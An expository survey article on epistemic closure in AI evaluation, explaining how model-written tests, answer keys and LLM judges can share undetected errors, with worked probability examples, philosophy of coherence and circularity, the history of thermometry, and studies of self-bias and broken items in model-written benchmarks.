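# Epistemic closure in AI evaluation: when models write the tests, the answers and the verdicts

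## What it means for an evaluation to be closed

Developers and researchers find out what an AI model can do, and how it behaves, by setting it tasks and marking the results. People used to write most of the tasks and supply the right answers, and people or simple programs marked the results. Models now do much of this work, often on the output of other models and sometimes on their own output. Epistemic closure is the extreme case of this shift. An evaluation is *closed* when every step depends only on evidence that the participating models produced. Such an evaluation can run smoothly and return precise scores but still be wrong, because nothing in it can contradict an error that all the models share.

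An *evaluation pipeline* is the whole process from writing a task to reaching a score or decision. A task author writes the question or sets up the assignment, and an answer key holds the reference answers. The *system under test*, which may be a plain model or an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps), produces a response. A *judge*, a model acting as examiner, reads the response and returns a score or verdict, with or without access to the key. If there are several judges, or several runs of one judge, a rule such as majority vote combines their verdicts. Based on the result, a developer may release the model, a researcher may rank it above a rival, or a training program may reward it. One model can fill all of these roles.

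### How models came to fill the roles

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early evaluation with a model at every working step. DeepMind's language model Gopher wrote half a million opening questions, a chatbot version of Gopher answered them, and a smaller Gopher flagged 3.7% of the replies as offensive. This gave the team 18,444 failures to study. The comparison set, written by paid people, had only 2,598 opening questions. The pipeline was not closed, because the smaller Gopher had learned what counts as offensive from an outside dataset of conversations. When the team trained the question writer to provoke as much offence as possible, it drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but its questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible".

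Models took over much of the judging from 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions by hand and asked GPT-4 which of two chatbots had answered better. GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with one another. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can judge which answers people prefer. On matters of fact, it was much more reliable when it had a reference solution to compare with. In a small test on mathematics, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in only 3 of 20 with one. Its verdicts therefore depended heavily on the reference solution, and on whoever wrote it.

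By 2026 models were running entire evaluations. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads an agent's source code, plans an evaluation, writes the test cases, runs them, writes the scoring code and reports the results. In 65% of cases, its evaluation ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt. The failures the team counted included a clear case of closure, in which evaluations used the agent's own predictions as the correct answers and so returned the same score whatever the agent did. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), agents build entire benchmarks, including the programs that check the answers. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses models to audit existing benchmarks for faults.

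### A dose that changed

Donanemab, which Eli Lilly sells as Kisunla, is an infusion for early Alzheimer's disease. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in July 2024. Patients at first received 700 mg every four weeks for three infusions and 1,400 mg after that. A new label in July 2025 made the increase more gradual. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, lists the current doses as 350, 700 and 1,050 mg, followed by 1,400 mg. According to Eli Lilly's *FDA approves updated label for Lilly's Kisunla (donanemab-azbt) with new dosing* (2025), 14% of trial patients on the new schedule had a form of brain swelling by week 24, compared with 24% on the old one. The swelling usually causes no symptoms but can be fatal.

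Suppose that a model whose training data end in early 2025 runs a test of medical assistants. It writes the question "What is the recommended first dose of donanemab?" and puts 700 mg in the key. An assistant with equally old training data answers 700 mg, and the model, now acting as judge, marks the answer right. A newer assistant correctly answers 350 mg, and the judge marks it wrong. Running the judge again would very likely produce the same verdict. The question, the key, the verdict and any explanation from the judge are all consistent with one another, yet the test ranks the outdated assistant above the newer one. Checking the total dose would not reveal the error either, because the old and new schedules both add up to 2,100 mg over the first three infusions.

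The explanation may even make things worse. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that outdated advice is harder to detect when it comes with evidence that used to be valid. Its example is a drug for advanced urothelial cancer, the most common kind of bladder cancer. Guidance from 2024 cited a 27% response rate and an accelerated US approval. The 2025 European guideline dropped the recommendation after that approval was withdrawn. A judge trained on the older guidance could cite real figures to support a verdict that no longer holds.

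The donanemab test is invented, but models do repeat outdated guidance. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from medical guidelines that had changed, each with the current and the outdated recommendation among the options. GPT-5 chose the current one 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the date where a model's training data end. The researchers suggest this may be because new guidance appears less often in the training text than guidance that people have cited for years. If so, a model may put the old dose in its answer key even when the new label came out before its training cutoff.

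What would expose the error? Take the original pipeline and change one part at a time.

Using another model as judge may or may not help. The new judge must have learned the 2025 schedule and be allowed to overrule the key. If it is instructed to mark answers against the key, it will mark 350 mg wrong even if it has learned the new schedule. If its training data are as old as the first model's, its verdict will probably match the key anyway, and the match will look like confirmation. Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, though how often is an empirical matter. Even if the second judge rejects the key, the result is a disagreement between two models, and somebody still has to find out which is right.

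A judge that can see the current label has a much better chance, since the text contradicts the key, but it still has to use what it reads. The evidence on this comes from models that answer questions, though a judge has to do the same kind of reading. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, seven physicians assessed GPT-4, by now an old model, on five hepatitis B cases for which the 2015 and 2024 World Health Organization guidelines called for different treatment. Agreement with the new guideline rose from 51% to 91% when GPT-4 had access to it. Newer models still don't always make full use of new guidance. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the guideline that replaced it. The best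 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it completely in only 77.9%. A change to a single number is presumably among the easier cases.

Someone also has to supply the right document, because last year's label would only confirm the old dose. Leaving the search to the model is unreliable. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools, one toolkit raised its accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, and another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure they traced, the model found the correct guideline but still answered wrongly, which they attributed mainly to conflicting documents from a web search.

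A pharmacist who looks up the current label and records 350 mg as the correct answer exposes the error, whatever the models have in common. But this corrects only one question, and the next may have the same fault. Pharmacists can also be wrong, even though they are outside the pipeline. One who works from memory, or who sees the key first and trusts it, could easily write down 700 mg too.

### Inside and outside the pipeline

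The old dose is an example of a *shared assumption*, a belief or habit common to the models that write, answer and judge, so that none of them questions it. The only support the unaltered pipeline offers for its results is *internal consistency*, or agreement among its own outputs, such as answer, key and verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised that share to 77.5%, but the researchers cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

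The label and the pharmacist's record are *external evidence*, which means information whose content the pipeline's models do not determine. Measurements, the behaviour of a program when it runs, source documents and verdicts that a person reached independently also count, whatever route they arrive by. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes an agent that makes a claim and then consults an "expert" tool, which is itself a language model. The system files the tool's reply as an observation and counts it in favour of the claim. One model's opinion is then treated as evidence for another's merely because it passed through a tool. The paper adds that a stronger model behind the tool would not fix the problem. That is right about the classification, since the reply would still not be an observation. It would go too far as a prediction about errors, because a stronger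 model with newer training data might well correct the dose.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem as a "closed-world limit". A judge that sees only the response and the materials supplied with it may lack the facts it needs for a verdict, such as whether a claimed dosage matches current prescribing information. The survey favours judges that can look up such facts. But a judge's access to tools doesn't determine whether the evaluation is closed. An evaluation can be open even if the judge's inputs are fixed, for example when a pharmacist wrote the answer key, and giving the judge a dozen tools can still leave it closed if every tool's output comes from a model.

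Few real pipelines are wholly closed or wholly open. *STELLAR-E* (2026) compares several automatic ones, including YourBench, which draws its questions and answers from documents and checks the citations, and BenchAgents, which uses agents to plan, write, validate and evaluate the test items without any input documents. Closure can also differ from step to step within one pipeline, as in the study by Zeng and colleagues. They started with pairs of old and new guidelines from outside the pipeline. GPT-5 then extracted 1,709 changed recommendations from these pairs (152 of them changes of dose or schedule), verified them in a separate pass and judged the models' answers. The researchers warn that these stages may share biases.

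The researchers checked GPT-5's verdicts in two ways. First, GPT-5.6 Sol rejudged the answers of their main test model, Qwen3-4B, and found a gap of 31.4 percentage points between recognising a change and carrying it over completely, close to GPT-5's 32.3. Two physicians then assessed 300 answers and found a gap of 40.3 points, compared with GPT-5's 34.0 on the same answers, mostly because GPT-5 had been more willing to call an answer complete. The main finding held, but the physicians' figure differed from GPT-5's by much more than the second model's had. The physicians worked with the updated recommendations that GPT-5 had extracted, alongside the guideline evidence. Their labels are therefore a thorough test of GPT-5's judging but barely test the answer key, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has checked all the extracted revisions by hand.

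### Other meanings of the phrase

Philosophers use "epistemic closure" for the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, also knows the other or is at least in a position to know it. A pharmacist who knows that the first infusion is 350 mg can know that it is under 500 mg. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick denied that the principle holds in general. That debate is not about being cut off from evidence, and the principle does not apply to the outdated key, since nobody can know something false.

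The political use of "epistemic closure" is closer to the meaning here. Around 2010 the American writer Julian Sanchez applied the phrase to conservative media that relied on one another for their facts and dismissed contrary reports because of where they came from. An evaluation pipeline can end up in much the same position even if nobody dismisses contrary reports, because it may have no way to receive them. Such a pipeline is easier to open than a political movement, since attaching a document may be enough.

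Closed evaluation is still useful. If an assistant had answered 7,000 mg, the pipeline with the outdated key would have correctly marked it wrong. Zhou and colleagues had a model judge which of two automatically written evaluations was better, and it picked the same overall winner as the majority of three human experts in 39 of 40 cases. The problem is errors that the author, the key and the judge share, and it grows when the verdicts feed back into the models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that when models, tasks and rewards all adapt together, progress by the system's own measure can diverge from capability measured from outside, and it calls for external tests that stay fixed while the rest changes. Such tests require money and expert time, so it is important to know which errors a pipeline of models can find on its own, which it will miss however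 often it runs, and how little outside evidence would catch the ones it misses.

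## What agreement and consistency can show

If two judges return opposite verdicts on the same yes/no question, at least one of them is wrong, and anyone can tell this without knowing the answer or anything about the subject. If both return "yes", they may both be right or both be wrong. More generally, a contradiction between pipeline outputs that should fit together, such as an answer and its key or two runs of one judge, proves that there is an error somewhere, but consistency between them does not prove that any of them is correct.

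A contradiction between two outputs proves an error only if the question has a single right answer. Two judges who prefer different poems, for example, may both be judging well. Even when there is an error, the contradiction doesn't show which output is wrong.

### Two worlds with the same outputs

A cleverer analysis of the outputs can't get round the rule. Suppose the right answer to some question differs between two possible worlds, but a pipeline would produce exactly the same outputs in both. Any calculation on those outputs, such as a majority vote, a confidence score or a statistical model of the judges' errors, will then give the same result in both worlds, and that result can be right in at most one of them. The outdated drug dose is an example, because a model whose training data end in early 2025 writes the same answer key whether or not the label changed that July. Even a million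 runs won't show which world is the real one if the verdicts vary at random but each verdict has the same probability in both worlds.

This indistinguishability argument covers only worlds in which the models' outputs match. Many facts do affect those outputs, because models learned from text that people wrote about the world. If France had a different capital, models would name a different city. Someone may also have good reasons, independent of the outputs, to think one of the two worlds much more probable. External evidence helps only if it would differ between the two worlds. A copy of the old label is external, but it doesn't help because it would be the same in both.

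### Two judges who agree

Agreement between judges can still make a verdict more likely to be correct, and how much more depends on whether the judges make the same errors. If two judges are each right on 90% of yes/no items and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the judges also agree when both are wrong. They therefore agree on 82% of items, and 98.8% of those shared verdicts (81/82) are correct.

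Now suppose B repeats half of A's errors. Both are wrong on 5% of items, and each is wrong alone on another 5%, so both are right on the remaining 85%. They agree on 90% of items and are correct on 85/90, or 94.4%, of these. If B repeats all of A's errors, they agree on everything and are right 90% of the time, the same as A alone.

| Share of A's errors that B repeats | Both right | Both wrong | Judges agree | Correct when they agree |
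|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 81% | 1% | 82% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 85% | 5% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 100% | 90.0% |

As the judges agree more often, their agreement becomes weaker evidence. Someone who runs the pipeline can see how often the judges agree, but can't work out the last column from that without knowing how accurate they are. If every answer in the true key were reversed, judges who were right on 90% of items would be right on 10%, with no change in their outputs or in how often they agree. There is usually good reason to think that judges do better than chance, but it comes from testing them on questions with known answers.

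Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer when there are more possible wrong answers. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, two independent judges who agree are right 99.6% of the time. That gain disappears if both judges tend to choose the same wrong option.

### Alarms that need no answer key

Disagreement between two judges limits how accurate both can be. If they differ on 30 of 100 yes/no items, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the 30, so at least one judge has made 15 or more errors and is right on at most 85 items. A developer who requires 90% accuracy from every judge can therefore tell, without an answer key, that at least one falls short.

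The same arithmetic applies when a judge is compared with itself. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 changed its verdict in 35% of cases. If each pair has one correct verdict, at least one of the two verdicts in each of those cases was wrong, which makes at least 17.5% of all verdicts wrong. There may be more errors in the 65% of cases where the verdict stayed the same, but swapping the order doesn't show how many.

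*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this idea into a general method for tests with any fixed set of grades, such as "model A is better", "model B is better" and "tie". The method goes through every possible count of each grade in the hidden answer key, for example 8 wins for A, 9 for B and 8 ties. For each set of counts, linear equations limit how many grades of each kind a judge can have got right, given the grades it handed out. The method raises an alarm if no set of counts would allow every judge to meet the required accuracy. The alarm cannot be false as long as the test has a correct key.

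The paper's worked example does not support its claim, however. The paper compares GPT-4's grades on 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench with the majority grades of the researchers who created that benchmark, and concludes that the two graders cannot both be right more than half the time on each kind of grade. But if the researchers' grades are all correct, GPT-4 is right on 3 of 4 wins for A, 10 of 18 wins for B and all 3 ties, so both graders are right more than half the time on each kind. This error does not invalidate the method, but the counterexample shows how limited the method is with two judges. The grades alone can never rule out that one judge is perfect, in which case the other's error rate equals their rate of disagreement. The method therefore cannot flag a problem with overall accuracy unless the judges disagree more often than the permitted error rate.

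Corrada-Emmanuel states explicitly that such alarms cannot identify the judge at fault. A developer can add a proposed answer key to the comparison as if it were another judge. An alarm may then reveal a conflict between the key and the judges, but somebody still has to find out which side is wrong. If the judges and the key all share a mistaken answer, there is no alarm.

### Consistent models that repeat mistakes

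A model can also contradict itself when it changes roles. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had models produce something with a stated property and then, in a separate prompt, judge whether it had that property. In one of their 12 tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer it. In another, the model gives an example of a concept, lists the example's attributes and checks the list. A Gemini 2.5 model described the six-yard line on a soccer field as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, and then rejected its own description.

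None of this requires an answer key. Over 3,951 trials with ten models and 491 concepts, the researchers found large differences in self-consistency that the models' scores on the original benchmark questions did not explain. Few of the results were random slips, since when the researchers repeated 200 trials five times each, an average of 92% of the runs matched the most common outcome.

The most consistent model is not necessarily the best judge. Mancoridis and Hitzig used a dataset of physician-confirmed medical mistakes by AI models. After adjusting for accuracy on a medical exam benchmark, they still found that the more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. The fitted relationship implies that a model that always agrees with itself has about three times the odds of repeating a mistake as one that agrees with itself only at chance level.

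The study gives only weak grounds for thinking that consistency makes a model worse. The association barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.036) once the analysis accounts for there being only ten models. Within a single model it almost disappears, so a model's consistency on a task such as triage is no guide to whether its mistakes occur there. Much of the effect also depends on one of the 12 tests, which concerns correct answers with incomplete explanations. A model that tends to say yes to whatever it reads will also look consistent and may let errors through. According to the study, separating this tendency from real consistency needs more work.

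The case against choosing a judge by its self-consistency is stronger. A model that consistently misjudges when a symptom is urgent can pass all these tests, because it makes the same mistake when it writes and when it checks. A failed test is more informative, although it doesn't show whether the error was in the writing or the checking. Repeated sampling has the same strengths and limits. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite earlier work in which pooling several answers from one model improved accuracy and disagreement between samples helped to find invented facts. Both techniques work on errors that vary between samples.

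### Checking a source against itself

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. If nothing can test the memory of the page, it cannot confirm the time. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle behind the example, that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". A second copy of the paper would still reveal a smudge or a torn page in the first. Similarly, running a judge twice can reveal an error that occurs in only one run, but it cannot confirm that the verdict is correct.

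In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum retells Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example of "bootstrapping", in which a driver named Roxanne reads her car's fuel gauge every day without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time, she uses the reading to form a belief about how much fuel is in the tank. She then notes that the reading matches what she believes is in the tank, and counts the gauge as right. After enough days, the gauge has a perfect record and she concludes that it is reliable. Roxanne's gauge does work, but a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record.

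Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, meaning one that can support a claim but could never count against it. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the automatic evaluations that used an agent's own predictions as the correct answers were also no-lose investigations. A dipstick would solve Roxanne's problem, because it could show an empty tank while the gauge showed a full one.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, took a milder view of circular support. Alston asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many were true, but this count itself relies on perception. To check whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody has to look, examine a photograph or read an instrument. The argument is therefore *epistemically* circular, because people can accept its premises only by relying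 on the source in question. It is not logically circular, because the premises don't include the conclusion that perception is reliable.

According to Alston, such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If having the right kind of experience is enough to justify a perceptual belief when there is no strong reason for doubt, people don't need to establish that their senses are reliable before using them, and the track record can support the conclusion. The argument cannot persuade anyone who doubts the senses, because that person will not accept the premises. Nor can it provide "full reflective assurance", because anyone who demands a justification for every premise will eventually have to appeal to the reliability of the senses again. A later paper, *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that even this moderate position has more serious drawbacks than Alston thought.

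Alston's defence does little to help developers. It concerns *basic* sources, for which every good argument must draw on the source itself. Perception may well be one, but a model judge is not, since people can compare its verdicts with documents, measurements and human labels. The audience for an evaluation also often includes people who doubt the judge, and a circular argument gives them no reason to stop doubting it. Alston's case also differs from Roxanne's, whose track record could only be perfect. A perceptual track record can turn out badly, because a second look may contradict the first, and Alston's imaginary record contains 3% false beliefs.

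### When coherence makes truth likelier

Coherentist philosophers hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. But coherence is internal to a system of beliefs, so it is unclear why it should be any guide to the world outside. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the isolation objection. A related objection is that any coherent system could be contradicted by another that is equally coherent. This is close to the argument from two worlds with the same outputs. Most influential coherentists have replied by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. In an evaluation pipeline, external evidence would play that role.

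C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because each of them could have told so many different false ones. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement could have this effect even if no witness had any credibility alone. Olsson proved in 2002 that, on the usual definitions, it cannot. Let E₁ and E₂ be two reports of a claim A, and suppose that once the truth about A is fixed, neither report affects the chance of the other. If neither report alone changes the probability of A, then each is equally likely whether A is true or false. The same holds for the two together, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). Agreement can therefore strengthen only the credibility that the sources already have.

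Not everyone accepts these definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer, who gave the first argument of this kind, now prefers a different definition of independence. Ted Poston's view, also reported there, is that the result reflects the probabilistic framework and does not carry over to theories that define coherence in terms of explanation. But probability is the natural framework for judges whose verdicts are right or wrong at a measurable rate.

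In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) argue that a coherent story deserves more confidence only when its sources are independent and partially reliable, meaning better than a coin flip but not infallible. In their murder case, one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but that adds little confidence if the witnesses had a chance to confer, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them reported what they inferred from it.

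They also give a formula. Suppose that n sources each report one claim. Let p be the chance of a report if its claim is true, q the chance if it is false, and x = q/p. Let a₀ be the probability, before any reports, that all the claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Once all the reports are in, the probability that every claim is true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

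For two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time, x is 1/9. If both report the same claim, and it was as likely to be true as false beforehand, then a₀ and a₂ are both 0.5, a₁ is zero, and the formula gives 98.8%, as in the table. If the sources are no better than chance, x is 1 and the result is a₀, the probability before any reports. The starting probability also matters a great deal. If one answer in a hundred contains a certain fault and both of the 90%-accurate judges report that fault in an answer, the chance that it is there is only 45%.

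Even with independent, partially reliable sources, more coherent claims are not always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, other things being equal. Their proof uses two sets of three claims. Which set is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are, so any fixed ranking by coherence will sometimes be wrong. Olsson reached a similar result by another route. These results rule out only a guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. It adds that incoherence is often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs, which is a weaker form of the one-way rule.

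### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

The history of the thermometer is a strong reply to all this. Early makers had no accurate thermometer to check their instruments against. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes). People nevertheless made thermometers accurate by correcting them against one another, as the philosopher Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the book that the notes accompany.

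The makers did have a rough standard, the feeling of hot and cold. It was good enough to show that the rise of a column of liquid was related to heat. The instruments could then correct the feeling. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but a thermometer gives one reading. Later investigators looked for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, and found that even the boiling of water was less regular than they had assumed. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. In The HPS Podcast's summary, inquiry begins "from an imperfect position" and uses its own results to correct the starting point.

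In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault relied heavily on agreement to assess thermometers, comparing those of the same kind with one another. The same situation cannot have several temperatures at once, so if such thermometers disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. Air thermometers agreed with one another better than rival kinds did. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Chang does not present this as a final proof. Regnault could always have varied something else, and he had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

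Regnault was applying the one-way rule, and it worked because every comparison depended on something he did not control. An air thermometer's reading, for example, depends on how air responds to warming, and no one could make that match mercury. The instruments could have disagreed in every comparison, and in some they did. But the method could not detect an error that all the instruments shared. According to the NYU notes, Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature, and his tests went up to only about 340°C. If air expands unevenly, every air thermometer will distort the scale in the same way, and comparing them will never reveal it.

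The methods for measuring the heat of furnaces had even less support. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, judges that the alternatives to the potter Josiah Wedgwood's clay thermometer had no firmer basis than it did, and that the best argument for them was that they agreed with each other. But these alternatives relied on different physical effects, including the expansion of air and the time a hot object takes to cool, so a shared error was less likely than among several air thermometers.

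Chang, as quoted in the NYU notes, sees coherentism as "a philosophy of progress, rather than justification". On that view, his history gives real reason to hope that models could improve one another without a trusted answer key, provided that each round adds new observations of the world. If models only reread one another's text, their answers may converge without any new observations. Training data does give models some contact with the world, but they all share much of that text, and none of it is newer than the training cutoff.

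### Assumptions in tests that people write

People build unexamined assumptions into their tests as well. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that every benchmark contains a theory of the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers treat a high score as evidence of the ability in general, and developers optimise for the score. Eventually the field understands the ability as whatever the benchmark rewards. Kalaitzidis proposes checking whether a system without the relevant mechanism could still pass, and applies this check to a 2026 proposal for "autonomous learning" by Dupoux and colleagues. They complain that human experts still have to organise everything an AI system learns. On Kalaitzidis's reading, however, they would measure success by performance on well-defined tasks, and a system could perform well on those without learning autonomously.

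This is an argument with one worked case, and other researchers may disagree about what autonomous learning requires. Its central point is hard to dispute, because it is the indistinguishability argument applied to scores. If two systems work differently but give the same answers on a test, no analysis of those answers will tell them apart. So human authorship does not make a test valid, though human-made tests may still be better than closed ones. A multiple-choice exam whose answers come from clinical trials may measure medical skill poorly, but it can expose a mistake that every model makes.

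## Tests and answer keys written by models

When a model writes a test, three things can go wrong. The answer key may contain errors. The questions may suit the model that wrote them, even if the key is correct. Or the test may lack questions that nobody in the pipeline thought to ask. These faults enter at different steps, and a check that finds one will often miss the others.

### From topic list to score

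In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini to write both the questions and the reference answers. They combined 55 subdomains from nine engineering fields with seven kinds of task, such as calculation and troubleshooting, and three levels of difficulty. The model wrote 50 questions for each of the 1,155 combinations. Scripts removed malformed items and exact duplicates, and GPT-5.1 rated the quality of a random tenth of the remaining items. Seven models then answered more than 5,000 of the questions. Three other models, which were given the reference answers, scored each response from 1 to 5.

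Errors can enter at every step, and later steps catch only some of them. The topic list leaves out nuclear and biomedical engineering, as the researchers acknowledge, and filtering cannot fill that gap because it works only on existing questions. The model that writes the questions and answers may produce an ambiguous question, a wrong answer or an outdated design rule. A second model can catch these errors during filtering if it has more accurate knowledge, though in ERI it checked only a tenth of the items. A judge model may also have that knowledge, but it is given the wrong answer as the standard. Judging can also add errors, since many judges favor text in their own style.

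People also make mistakes when they write tests. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that tasks written by experts often contain hidden assumptions and fragile scoring rules that human annotators do not reliably catch. Their remedy is an agent that audits each task, so models can also help repair tests that people wrote.

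### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 questions and an answer key with 120 wrong answers. If it gives the same answers when it takes its own test, it scores 100%, although its true score is 88%. A better model answers 950 questions correctly, including all 120 where the key is wrong. It loses marks on those 120 as well as on the 50 it got wrong, so it scores 83% and ranks below the model that wrote the test.

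Real models do not repeat every mistake. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain on tests they wrote themselves. It divided a model's score on a test by the average score of a group of reference models, so that easy and hard tests could be compared. A model's *self-bias* is this ratio on its own test minus the ratio on a human-written test. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that matched the reference average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above the reference average on its own.

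The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time. In mathematics, letting a model reword the human questions gave it an advantage of 0.021. The advantage was 0.025 when the test used the model's choice of questions, with new wording and a new key, and 0.092 when it used the human questions with the model's own answers as the key. These effects overlap, since they add up to more than the total of 0.103, and the second comparison used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators. Still, wrong keys clearly contributed most, and the pattern was the same in language understanding.

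SILENCER, the paper's method, has several models write tests together. The models share topics and reword one another's questions, and each model revises its answer key after seeing the others' answers. The method then combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined result. In mathematics, self-bias fell from 0.12 to 0.014, and the correlation with scores on the human-written test rose from 0.79 to 0.94. Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. Averaged over all tasks and settings, the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

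This is strong evidence for model-written tests because they were judged against questions written by people. However, those human-written questions are an imperfect standard. Yuan and colleagues traced some models' relatively poor scores on every model-written test to human-written questions that had leaked into those models' training data. Newly written questions avoid that problem.

In mathematics, the revisions almost eliminated the advantage models had on tests they wrote themselves, but left wrong answers in the keys. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the answers to be right before the revisions and 89.2% after, so by its judgment about one in nine was still wrong. Mixing tests written by several models spreads the wrong answers so that no single model gains much from them, but a better model that rejects those answers still loses marks.

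Filtering can remove some bad keys. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. A panel of at least ten models answered them, and automatic checks and a separate judge looked for ambiguity, wrong keys and broken instructions. The filters removed 10.7% of the questions overall, from 3.5% of those written by GPT-5 Mini to 14.1% of those written by a Qwen3 model.

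The researchers also found that models with more broken questions wrote tests that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (r = −0.62). They conclude that many tests look hard only because they are faulty. That may be true, but the correlation is based on six test-writing models, and it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 Mini.

A panel of models cannot always determine whether an answer key is correct. If all the models reject the key, it may be wrong, or the question may be very hard. A question with a wrong key stays in the test if every model makes the same mistake as the question's author.

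### Broken items that nobody read

Some faults in model-written tests are unrelated to what a model knows. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, tested judges with Turkish items that each paired a faithful answer about a short text with a false one. GLM-5.2 picked the faithful answer on about 64% of 500 items that DeepSeek had written, compared with 96% on a standard English set, so it seemed much worse at judging Turkish.

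Further checks made this more convincing. The gap first appeared on 50 items and persisted on 500. Technical reports on the GLM family described training text that was mostly Chinese and English, which could explain the gap. When Gemini wrote the items instead, GLM answered all of them correctly, so the problem seemed to be how GLM handled DeepSeek's writing.

Ballı then read the items and found that none of DeepSeek's false answers was a proper answer. In 81% of the items, the text broke off after a polite opening such as "Of course". In 12% it repeated the faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments. A single setting had limited both the judges and DeepSeek to five tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B" but not for DeepSeek to write an answer. With the limit corrected, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's items too.

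Ballı concludes that only reading the items exposed the fault. This is slightly too strong, because an earlier check had shown that DeepSeek's false answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. Ballı had used that difference as part of the explanation instead of treating it as a warning. A majority vote of three judges would have hidden the problem almost completely, since it picked the faithful answer on 96% of the broken items.

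Judges do not always penalise missing text either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared five judges' scores for 35 truncated responses with their scores for 365 complete ones. All five gave the truncated responses lower marks for following instructions, but GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher for completeness, at 0.807 against 0.781. With so few truncated responses, this difference could be chance.

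False answers are easier to check if a program makes them by editing correct ones. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this with edits such as dropping sentences, reordering them or changing numbers. In a small demonstration, Ballı's program was supposed to change a number in each of 50 sentences but skipped 20. Comparing each sentence with its original revealed all 20, though this was an easy case. Such edits cover a narrower and less natural range of errors than false answers written from scratch.

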